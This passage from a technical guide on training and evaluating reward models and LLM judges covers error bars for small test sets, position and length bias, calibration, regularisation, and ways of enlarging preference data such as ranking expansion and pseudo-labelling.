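| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks by an irrelevant feature of the answers | 50% | 50% |
| Right on 72% of pairs, unaffected by order | 72% | 72% |
| Right in both orders on 44%, swayed by order on the other 56% | 72% | 44% |

An untrained Llama-3.1-8B reached a consistent accuracy of about 31% on one of the test sets that Singh and colleagues built, a little better than the 25% expected from guessing independently in each order. For a scalar reward model, consistent accuracy and plain accuracy are the same, apart from ties. A comparison of the team's scalar judge with a generative one should therefore use the same measure for both. If cost allows only one order, the better answer has to come first in a random half of the pairs. Otherwise a judge that always picks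 the first answer could score 100%.

### How much 200 pairs can show

If the held-out pairs are independent, the standard error of accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy and n is the number of pairs. For 75% accuracy on 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±6 points.

Four pairs on one prompt aren't independent, however. A judge that misunderstands the prompt may get all four wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on one pair and being right on another pair from the same prompt. With m pairs per prompt, the variance grows by what survey statisticians call the design effect:

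design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 pairs therefore give about as much precision as 105 independent pairs, and the margin widens to about ±8 percentage points. The table shows the corresponding figures for other test sets at 75% accuracy and the same ρ.

| Pairs | Prompts | Pairs per prompt | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | ±6.0 points |
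| 200 | 50 | 4 | ±8.3 |
| 400 | 50 | 8 | ±7.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | ±5.8 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 1 | ±2.0 |
| 3,420 | 855 | 4 | ±2.0 |

Doubling the number of prompts in the test set makes the estimate of held-out accuracy much more precise, while doubling the labels on the same 50 prompts hardly improves it. For a fixed number of labels, the best test set has one pair per prompt, provided that new prompts are easy to get.

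The 0.3 is an assumption that the team can replace with its own data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for a clustered standard error. The team first subtracts the overall accuracy from each pair's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). It then adds up these differences within each prompt and squares each total. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of pairs. On real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors from 1.1 to 3 times as large as the simple ones.

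Ignoring the clusters can make confidence intervals far too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85% with ten templates and 97% with fifty, so the team's 50 prompts are probably enough to estimate the clustering from its own results.

Miller recommends the normal approximation behind the ±1.96, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it usually gives error bars that are much too small below a few hundred items. For a single accuracy near 75% on 200 pairs, the choice of formula barely matters, and the clustering matters far more. The normal formula gives 69.0% to 81.0%, and the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, gives 68.6% to 80.5%. But on a subset of 20 pairs with 18 correct, the normal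 formula gives an impossible upper limit of 103%, while Wilson gives 97%. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, because in simulations they were nearly always too narrow.

Accuracy estimates quickly lose precision when the held-out set is divided into subsets. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports margins of error of 6 to 8 points for its maths and instruction-following categories, which have 183 and 159 items.

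Given these margins, the fall from 72% to 63% on the newer model's answers could be due to chance. If the two sets of 200 pairs use different prompts, with four pairs on each, the nine-point difference has a margin of about ±13 points. If both generators answered the same 50 prompts, some of the chance variation from the choice of prompts cancels out. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two generators' pairs on a prompt, the margin shrinks to about ±10 points, which is still larger than the difference. The team has a reason to suspect response shift, but it should collect more prompts before paying for a refresh.

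An interval of this kind does not cover variation in the judge itself. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications when they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. For a judge trained on 300 pairs, the random seed and the order of the data may add similar unmeasured variation, so it is worth training the judge several times and reporting the spread in accuracy.

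### Comparing two judges

Two judges tested on the same pairs mostly get the same ones right, and only the pairs that exactly one judge gets right help show which is better. Suppose the team runs two judges on its 400 test pairs. On 350 pairs, both are right or both are wrong. Of the other 50, the new judge gets 30 right and the old one gets 20. The new judge is ahead by 10 pairs in 400, or 2.5 percentage points.

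McNemar's test uses only the 50 disagreements. If the judges were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 16% of the time. This figure comes from the mid-p version of the test, which Arawjo recommends and which gives half weight to the exact split observed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +6 points, so the team has no good evidence that the new judge is better. A split of 32 to 18 would just have reached the usual 5% threshold, and accounting for clustering by prompt would probably require a more uneven split.

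The paired analysis is still well worth using, because it gives a margin of ±3.5 points on the difference, compared with ±6 if the two accuracies are treated as if they came from separate test sets. But the team would need about 1,570 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2.5-point advantage at this rate of disagreement. It could not reliably detect most small improvements to a judge with a test set it could afford.

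The more judges the team compares, the more likely it is that one will look better than another by chance. There are 15 possible pairs among six judges, and if all six are equally good, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant without correction is roughly one in three. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for all of them, including those the user did not plan to report.

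### Calibration and length-matched pairs

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter later, especially if they will be used as rewards, because accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful a judge is in that role.

A judge is *calibrated* if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its choice a probability of 70%, and likewise at other levels. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups the pairs into bins by the judge's confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each. On small sets, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error by chance, about five points with 200 pairs in five equal bins and accuracies around 75%.

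Average confidence minus accuracy is a simpler measure and more reliable on 200 pairs. If the team's judge averages 95% confidence but gets 72% right, it is overconfident by 23 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

To find out whether the judge relies on length, the team can group its held-out pairs by which answer is longer. Suppose the results come out like this:

| Preferred answer is | Pairs | Judge correct | Always picking the longer answer |
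|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10% longer | 120 | 108 (90%) | 120 |
| within 10% of the other | 40 | 24 (60%) | about 20 |
| more than 10% shorter | 40 | 12 (30%) | 0 |
| All pairs | 200 | 144 (72%) | about 140 (70%) |

The judge's 72% is barely above what counting words would achieve. Accuracy on the length-matched pairs shows how well the judge does when length doesn't help, but with only 40 pairs the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 74%, so the team can't distinguish the result from guessing. The gap between 90% accuracy when the longer answer won and 30% when the shorter one won is much clearer evidence that the judge relies on length. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as raters sometimes choosing a long answer by mistake or the short winners being closer calls, but these are unlikely to explain all 60 points. Length-matched pairs can still differ in other features, and the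 team can make the same table for bullet points or a confident tone.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

Whether 72% is a good score depends on how often raters agree with each other. The team can measure this by having a second rater label the held-out pairs. If the two raters agree on 72.6% of pairs, as the InstructGPT labellers did, the judge already matches the first rater about as often as the second rater does.

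A judge can score somewhat higher than that. If raters err independently about 16% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect judge would score 84%, because it would be marked wrong only on the pairs with wrong labels. *TripScore* (2025) applies the same reasoning to travel plans, with three possible labels instead of two, and estimates a ceiling of 83.9% from 71.7% agreement between annotators.

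The team can also estimate the judge's true accuracy from its measured score. If t is the share of pairs the judge gets right, then 0.72 = 0.836t + 0.164(1 − t), which gives t ≈ 83%. This estimate is probably too high, because mistakes the judge shares with the raters, such as overrating long answers, count as agreement. Under the same assumption, taking the majority of three labels per pair would raise a perfect judge's score from 84% to about 93%, though the extra labels might be more useful on new prompts.

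*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test of whether a judge can replace one human annotator. The test needs at least three human labels on each item. It repeatedly draws three of them, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks that agreement among the three doesn't fall by more than a small margin. An earlier version, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), required the same people to label every item. About 100 items are often enough for the new test. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

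Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, human agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of preferences between text answers, and below 0.2 on most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs. If the two answers are chosen equally often overall, 0.28 means people agree on about 64% of pairs. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

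### Using the judge alongside a few human labels

A judge that agrees well with human labels still can't safely replace them when comparing two models. If the judge favours long answers and one model writes longer ones, the bias shifts every comparison in that model's favour, and more verdicts only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. In simulations by Arawjo, a judge with near-perfect agreement by the usual standards (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) still produced false positives about 37% of the time when its bias was strong.

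The remedy that Arawjo recommends is *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random sample of the items, the analyst measures the judge's average error on that sample, and then subtracts the error from the judge's average over all the items. The sample should contain at least 30 human labels for each model under comparison, and none of them should have played a part in tuning the judge. How much the judge contributes depends on ρ, here the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels:

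effective human labels = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

where N_lab is the number of items with human labels and N the total number. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

The team's judge narrowly fails this standard. For an evenly balanced two-way choice, an accuracy of 72% corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 and a ρ² of 0.19. With 200 human labels and 2,000 pairs in all, the judge's verdicts would add the equivalent of about 42 labels. Label noise is partly responsible, since even a perfect judge would reach a ρ² of only 0.45 when scored against single raters who err 16% of the time.

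## Fitting the judge on the original labels

Before training a judge, the team should measure how well a strong language model judges its pairs when prompted with only the criterion and a few labelled examples. If a trained judge can't beat this baseline, the labels would have been more useful for testing.

### The prompted baseline

The example pairs should come from the 75 training prompts. The better answer should come first in half of them, and the shorter answer should be the better one in some. The team should also try the prompt with and without a request to reason first, because the request can lower accuracy. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Think-J* that it made almost no difference to one small model's accuracy on RewardBench (77.5% against 77.4%) but cut another's from 68.8% to 58.8%.

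With enough data, trained judges match human labels better than prompted ones where preferences are hard to put into words. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter judges on 50,000 to 120,000 human-labelled pairs per subject. On creative writing, a trained scalar judge matched the human labels on 69.4% of pairs, compared with 55.6% for a prompted GPT-4o. On code, the two differed by about one percentage point.

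Training on a few hundred labels helps much less. Fine-tuning on 256 labels per source made two of the four judges in *JudgeProfile* worse than they were without it. Larger sets can also do harm. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on just under 10,000 pairs to output verdicts directly, one rose from 77.4% to 83.5% and the other fell from 68.8% to 54.6%.

The team can compare its trained judge with the baseline by cross-validation on the training prompts, which gives 300 paired results. Suppose only the trained judge is right on 42 pairs and only the baseline is right on 33. The trained judge is three percentage points ahead, but the margin of error is almost ±6 points, even before allowing for clustering. The team should then keep the baseline, which at least hasn't been fitted to the quirks of one generator's answers.

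### Separate scores or a direct comparison

If the team does train a judge, it has to choose between a scalar reward model, which scores each answer separately, and a *comparison model*, which reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. The comparison model's probabilities for the two orders may not add up to one, so the team should train it on each pair in both orders and average the two results.

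Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a comparison model depends less on the source of its training answers than a scalar reward model does. Their argument assumes unlimited data. A scalar reward model's scores then reproduce each answer's average chance of beating the answers in the training distribution. Common answers count for more in that average, so a generator that favours different answers leads to different scores. A comparison model learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, which is the same whichever generator wrote them.

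One of their examples has three raters and three answers. The first rater ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If nearly all the training answers are C, the scalar model learns that C usually beats A and B usually beats C, so it gives B an 80% chance of beating A, even though two of the three raters prefer A. If nearly all the answers are A, the model gets A against B right but B against C wrong.

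The generator matters in this way only where the Bradley–Terry model fails. If the model holds exactly, a judge fitted to unlimited data will have the same score differences whichever generator is used, provided it writes each answer at least occasionally.

Munos and colleagues concede that with finite data or an imperfect model, a comparison model may still depend on the training distribution, because its accuracy depends on how much data lies nearby. This limitation matters more to the team than the argument does, because its 300 pairs all come from one generator. Either kind of judge would have to extrapolate to a newer model's answers from the features it has learnt. In the earlier example with quality and length, a comparison model would have the same standard error of 0.41, because the error comes from the pairs. It would also have extra ways to fit the labels, such as weighting length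 differently for the first answer than for the second. A scalar model rules these out, along with circular preferences. With 300 pairs, those restrictions probably help more than they hurt.

The measured differences between comparison and scalar models are small. Munos and colleagues trained both on 92,820 pairs of summaries and report peak test accuracies of about 78% for the comparison model and 76% for the scalar one. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference on any of their three subjects. Neither experiment isolated the effect of changing the generator, which is where the comparison model is supposed to do better.

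### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative judge has a different advantage because it can already judge before training, whereas a scalar reward model starts with a new, randomly weighted scoring layer. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes the scalar model better at fitting the labels and more sensitive to their biases.

One experiment added biases to a maths dataset in which the preferred answer was always correct and the other always wrong. In one version, GPT-4o padded the correct answers with a restatement that added nothing. In the other, it gave the correct and incorrect answers different styles. The test set reversed the bias, so the wrong answers had the padding or the style that correct answers had in training. The bias affected the generative judge less than the scalar one. Writing a rationale reduced the effect further when more than 20% of the training pairs had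 the style bias, or more than 33% had the padding. On unaltered test pairs, rationales made no real difference.

The rationales are weak evidence of how the judge decided. In one case, the judge was given two answers to a question about how many metres of line soldiers had to lay each day, and the first contained an arithmetic error. The judge correctly picked the second, but in its rationale it described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and compared the two on presentation. As training made the verdicts more accurate, they became less consistent with the rationales.

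The training method matters at least as much as the form. Ye and colleagues had the model write several judgments of each pair, used the human label to sort them into correct and incorrect, and trained the model to favour the correct ones. This raised accuracy on creative writing from 53.6% to 72.4%. Training the model only to imitate the correct judgments reached 54.6%. Correct and incorrect judgments share most of their wording, so imitation mostly teaches the model that shared wording.

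Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, compared two ways of training a judge on the same set of about 9,000 examples. The judge trained on the verdicts alone averaged 76.6% across three benchmarks, and the judge trained on a written argument followed by the verdict averaged 79.2%. But models such as o3 and Claude wrote the arguments, so the second judge received information that wasn't in the labels.

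### Scores taken from a language model's own probabilities

Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models, which have no scoring layer, depend much more on an answer's wording than explicit ones do.

To see why, consider how one training pair changes the score of a new answer. For a judge with a scoring layer, and with the activations underneath held fixed, the change is proportional to

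h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where h is the vector of activations for an answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the new answer's score rises if it means much the same as the preferred one, even if they share no words. An implicit reward model instead raises the probability of the exact words in the preferred answer. Probabilities at each position add up to one, so the increase can come at the expense of near-synonyms, and a paraphrase of a good answer can lose score.

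Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both judges reached 100% accuracy on these answers. On paraphrases, the judge with a scoring layer stayed at 100%, but the implicit judge fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed the implicit judge's preferences on them.

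They then trained both kinds from six language models on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and on a set of maths problems. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | Test | Scoring layer | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
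| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues trained one to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It was right on 99.3% of test pairs but never managed to write a valid route. This contradicts a popular explanation, which held that such a model must learn to do both.

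These results favour a scoring layer for a team whose next generator will answer similar prompts in different words. They don't show that a scoring layer is better in general, since the implicit judges trained on chat did ten points better on maths and code.

### Limiting the fit

The simplest way to limit overfitting is to train for only one or two passes over the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained judges with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on public dialogues, and the loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two passes. They explain the benefit of stopping early with a simplified case in which a fixed set of answers all start with equal scores. After one training step, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so the score of an answer compared only once has barely changed. If training continued to convergence, that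 single label would push the answer's score towards plus or minus infinity.

The team can choose the number of passes with the five-way split of its training prompts. It should watch the loss on the 15 unseen prompts, because accuracy on their 60 pairs moves in jumps of 1.7 points. It then averages the five loss curves, picks the number of passes with the lowest loss, and retrains on all 75 prompts for that long. (The best checkpoint for a judge that will serve as a reward may be a different one, as a later chapter discusses.)

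The loss also reveals overconfidence. A judge that is right 72% of the time but always 95% confident has an average loss of 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to each response in every pair. Dividing all its scores by 3.1 lowers its confidence to 72% and its loss to 0.59 without changing any rankings.

Softer labels limit how far apart the scores grow during training. If raters err about 16% of the time, the team can train towards a probability of 0.84 for the preferred answer instead of 1. The loss on each pair is then lowest when the scores differ by about 1.7.

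*Iterative data smoothing* softens each label by a different amount. After every pass, it moves the label part of the way towards the judge's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 for their language-model judges. If a pair starts with a label of 1 and the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 after the first pass, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. With a probability of only 0.3, the new label would be 0.51, and the pair would have almost no further effect on the ranking. The judge has time to learn patterns that recur across many pairs before the labels soften, but not to memorise isolated pairs.

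In the experiments on dialogues, the loss on unseen pairs kept falling with this method, whereas ordinary training overfitted. But the labels came from a larger reward model, with random noise added. Real raters also make systematic errors, which recur across pairs and so survive the smoothing. The method can also discard good labels. If the judge has learned to favour longer answers, the method treats pairs in which people rightly chose the shorter answer as mistakes and moves their labels towards 0.5, even though these are the most informative pairs the team has. Zhu and colleagues also restored the best checkpoint after each pass using a large validation set, which a team with 75 training prompts doesn't have.

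Small adapters restrict the judge less than their size suggests. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million, but that is still more than 200 weights per training pair, and a model has many such matrices. Fitting a few dozen weights on fixed attributes, as *JudgeProfile* does, restricts the judge much more.

The team can also protect the model's internal features, either by freezing them and training only the scoring layer or by giving the model a second task that depends on the same features. Ye and colleagues interpret rationale-writing as a second task of this kind, since biases in the labels affect the text of a rationale less than the verdict. In one version of the *Think-J* training, Huang and colleagues combined a loss for preferring good judgments with one for imitating them. Dropping the imitation loss lowered the score by two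 points on one model and about one point on the other.

An ensemble averages the scores of several judges, which removes some of the variation due to random seeds and data order. The five judges from cross-validation can form an ensemble that needs no extra training. But they share most of their training pairs, so they share most of the errors those pairs cause. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a score is right, because all five may have learnt to favour longer responses.

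### Recipes that use a few hundred examples

*Think-J* improved two judges using only 707 labelled pairs, but it relied on filtering a larger set and on reasoning written by another model. Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs from a carefully checked public dataset and kept the 1,496 that the untrained judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Merging similar prompts reduced these to 870, and a final check on accuracy left 707. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out its thinking on each pair, and the judge learnt to imitate it. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68.8% to 76.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 77.4% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 18 points on hard chat questions but lost five on ordinary ones.

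The selection seems to have mattered less than the source of the pairs and the reasoning. With Llama-3-8B, 1,000 random pairs from a clean dataset gave 75.4%, almost as good as the 707 selected pairs. Another 1,000 from a noisier collection of user votes gave 68.3%, no better than the untrained model. Leaving out the reasoning, or taking it from a weaker model, also lowered the results substantially. A team with 300 labels can't copy the filtering but can still check its labels and have a strong model write the reasoning.

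Fine-tuning on a narrow set can still produce a narrow judge. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its judges, which were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, outperformed GPT-4 on two test sets, one of them the project's own validation set. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that such judges have become classifiers for the task they were trained on. A plain classifier trained on the same data did equally well, which suggests that the judges made little use of their ability to generate text.

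Huang and colleagues report results that fit this account. The largest JudgeLM, trained on 100,000 examples, got 90.1% of RewardBench's chat pairs right but only 39.7% of its reasoning pairs. Qwen2.5-32B, prompted to judge but not trained for it, scored 96.2% and 86.9%. JudgeLM's older base model explains part of the gap, but it hardly explains a score below chance.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* also tests a compromise in which GPT-4 judges the half of the items where the fine-tuned judge is least confident. The team could use its prompted baseline in the same way, provided it first checks that its own fine-tuned judge is more accurate when it is more confident.

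### Signs of overfitting in the training curves

The team should plot the loss, accuracy and average score difference on both the training pairs and the unseen prompts. Several patterns suggest overfitting:

- The loss on unseen prompts rises while the training loss keeps falling. Accuracy may stay flat at this stage.
- Training accuracy passes the ceiling set by label noise, which is about 84% for the team. Its judge's 96% is well above that.
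- The training loss drops abruptly at the start of each new pass, when the judge meets pairs it has already seen.
- One outside test improves while another gets worse. When Chen and colleagues moved from 9,000 examples to their full training set, verdict-only training gained 2.1 points on RewardBench and lost 1.0 on another benchmark, RMB. Differences this small need repeated runs before they mean much.

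For judges trained by reinforcement learning, a sudden fall in reward late in training is another possible sign of overfitting. Chen and colleagues saw such a fall when they skipped the stage of imitating written arguments, and they suggest overfitting as a possible cause. Unstable optimisation could also produce this pattern.

### What limiting the fit cannot do

These methods change which judge the team gets, out of the many that fit the labels, but they add no information about what people prefer. In the earlier example, where the right weights on quality and length are 1 and 0, the labels give only a poor estimate of the difference between the two weights.

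Suppose the team penalises moving the weights away from a starting point, strongly enough to cut the standard error of the badly determined combination from 0.41 to about 0.20. The table shows the resulting weights on average and in an unlucky sample where that combination comes out two standard errors too low.

| Penalty pulls towards | Quality and length, on average | Quality and length, unlucky sample |
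|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| Zero weights | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.44 and 0.51 |
| A starting judge that already values only quality | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.71 and 0.29 |

Pulling towards zero hardly helps with the unlucky sample, and it gives length some weight even in an average one. The same penalty works well when the starting judge is already right. Early stopping and small adapters also keep a judge near its starting point, so they carry the same risk if the pretrained model favours long answers. The team can't tell from the 300 pairs which case it is in.

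## Making more pairs from existing rankings and sampled outputs

Limiting how closely the judge fits its training data adds no information about what people prefer, so the team may try to enlarge the training set instead. It can recombine the answers it already has, or have a generator write new ones and find some way to label them. Both approaches take little effort, but they add pairs much faster than they add information.

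### Swapping the order of the answers

A generative judge may favour an answer because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports on four judges that each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and could not declare a tie. Swapping the answers changed the winner on 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge and 53% for the least steady. Trained judges have the same problem. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order of the answers changed one trained judge's accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark by 46.2 points. The paper's new judge, which saw answers in random order during training, was much steadier, but the two judges also differed in other ways.

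The remedy is to train on every pair in both orders, reversing the label when the answers are swapped. The team's 300 pairs become 600 examples, and the first answer wins exactly half of them. Showing each pair once in a random order achieves this balance only on average, and with 300 pairs the first answer's share of wins would typically be about three percentage points from half.

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers in a pair gives it nothing new to learn from. If a team turns 300 pairs into 600 examples this way, one pass over the 600 amounts to two passes over the original 300, and two passes amount to four.

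### Expanding rankings

A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. If the team's raters had ranked five answers to each of the 75 training prompts, every ranking would give 10 pairs, for a total of 750.

The ten pairs from a ranking of five answers overlap heavily. A scalar reward model that orders the four pairs of adjacent answers correctly will automatically get the other six right. A single ranking error can also affect several pairs. If a rater mistakenly puts the second-best answer last, three of the ten labels are wrong.

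Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt. When they shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. An answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass used it in up to eight separate updates.

They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and averaging the loss over them. The model then scored each answer once, and all the comparisons contributed to the same update. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy and loss. It also saved computation, because the model processed nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

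Averaging also keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating training, as Lambert points out. Otherwise a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of six. The design effect from the chapter on splitting suggests that the two prompts should count roughly equally. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the 36 pairs are worth about 3.1 independent pairs and the six are worth 2.4.

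The design effect for the team's 750 pairs is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so they are worth about 203 independent pairs. The original 300, with four per prompt, are worth about 158. Labelling four pairs on each of 21 new prompts would add about as much as the 450 extra pairs did. Pairs from the same 75 prompts can't be worth more than 75/0.3 = 250 independent ones, however many the team makes. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for training.

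### Pairing an answer with one written for another prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combined answers across prompts to stop a judge from rewarding features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and bold type. They added four answers to each labelled pair, taken from two other pairs chosen at random. The two original answers fit the prompt, so each beats all four added answers, which gives eight new pairs. Any two added answers count as a tie, which gives six more. The added answers are about as long and as heavily formatted as the original two, so these features no longer help to predict the winner.

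Most of the 14 new pairs are too easy to be useful, because an off-topic answer is usually obvious. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary judge on a random half of them and kept only the pairs where the judge's probability was off by at least 0.2. They started with 700,000 pairs and ended with 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The judge improved from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The answers it picked as the best of 64 averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code are less affected by prompt-independent features, so there was less to gain on reasoning. Another possible reason for the fall is that training on off-topic answers does not teach the judge to find subtle errors in on-topic ones.

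The ties should be especially useful to the team because they require equal scores for two answers of different lengths, which pushes the weight on length towards zero. But they also push the weight on clear writing towards zero, because neither length nor clarity depends on the prompt. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, leaving out the ties barely changed the quality of policies trained with the judge.

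With 300 original pairs, the method would give the team up to 4,200 more. The answers taken from other pairs must come from different training prompts. If the team picked the other pairs at random, about one in a hundred would be from the same prompt, and the team would be labelling one answer as better than another when nobody had compared them.

### Letting the judge label new answers

The simplest way to label pairs of newly sampled answers is to use the judge's own verdicts as pseudo-labels. This accomplishes little, because training on a pair changes the score difference only when the label differs from the judge's probability. If the label is that probability, training on the pair changes nothing. If the label is that probability rounded to 0 or 1, training makes the judge more confident in the verdict it already gave.

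*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) makes each new training pair from the best and worst of 64 answers to a new prompt. The current policy generates the answers, and a base judge picks the two in an elimination tournament. A new scalar judge then trains on equal numbers of original and new pairs. In the experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, the base judge had trained on about 32,000 human-labelled pairs. The table gives the new judge's accuracy on human labels and how often its pick from 64 answers beat a single answer from the starting policy. A separate judge, trained on other human labels, compared these answers.

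| Training pairs | Accuracy (%) | Wins for its pick of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled only | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Plus two random answers, labelled by the base judge | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Plus the best answer against a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Plus the best answer against the worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Plain self-labelling made the judge slightly worse, while best-against-worst selection improved it. Part of the gain may have come simply from a better teacher. The base judge compared answers directly and was already 72.5% accurate, the same figure the new scalar judge reached. The new judge also trained on the policy's own answers, which helps explain why the answers it picked improved more than its accuracy did.

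Pace and colleagues prove that if the base judge's probability is never off by more than ε, a best-against-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of samples grows. But the proof requires a limit on the judge's worst error, and picking the top answer out of 64 tends to select the answers that the judge overrates most.

The two-feature example shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose a judge is right on 72% of random pairs and its errors have nothing to do with any feature the team cares about. Compare it with the length-favouring judge from that example, on a generator whose longer answers are mostly worse. If quality and scores are normally distributed, the pseudo-labels are right this often:

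| Judge | Two random answers | Best and worst of 8 | Best and worst of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 72% | 93% | over 99% |
| Favours length | 38% | 21% | 9% |

Selection therefore amplifies whatever the judge has learnt. Pace and colleagues saw no harm from using up to 64 samples, but their gains were smaller on datasets where the base judge was less accurate, so a judge trained on 300 pairs is a riskier starting point.

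### Using agreement as a label

Pseudo-labels can also come from agreement between several verdicts. In *ConsistRM* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues have a generative judge write eight verdicts on each pair. They average these, add the average of the pseudo-labels that the pair received in earlier rounds, and use the sign of the total as the new label. If the two averages cancel, the pair gives no reward in that round.

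An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 72.2% across five benchmarks, compared with 70.9% before training and 71.7% with a simple majority vote. Reinforcement learning on labelled data reached 72.5%. Adding a small reward for critiques that resembled the judge's other critiques of the same pair raised the result to 73.5%. The differences are modest, but they show that labels from agreement can be about as useful as supplied labels when the judge is already fairly good.

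Agreement between different judges would be better evidence if their errors were independent. Three judges that are each right 72% of the time would then all agree on about 40% of pairs and be right on 94% of those. But judges trained on the same pairs, or built on similar base models, share many errors. Keeping only the unanimous pairs also tends to discard pairs the team needs. If some judges rely on length and others on quality, they will agree mostly when the longer answer is better, so the discarded pairs will include those that could separate the two features.

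### What wrong pseudo-labels cost

Randomly flipping labels at a rate ε shrinks the signal from each label by a factor of 1 − 2ε (see the chapter on small label sets). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a bound on the trained model's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). If 20% of labels are flipped, each pair keeps about 36% (0.6²) of its information.

That figure holds for close pairs, and clearer pairs lose more. *ROPO* (2024) gives the probability that a model learns from randomly flipped labels:

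learned probability = P + (1 − 2P) × flip rate

where P is the true probability. With 20% flips, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the pair keeps only about 17% of its information.

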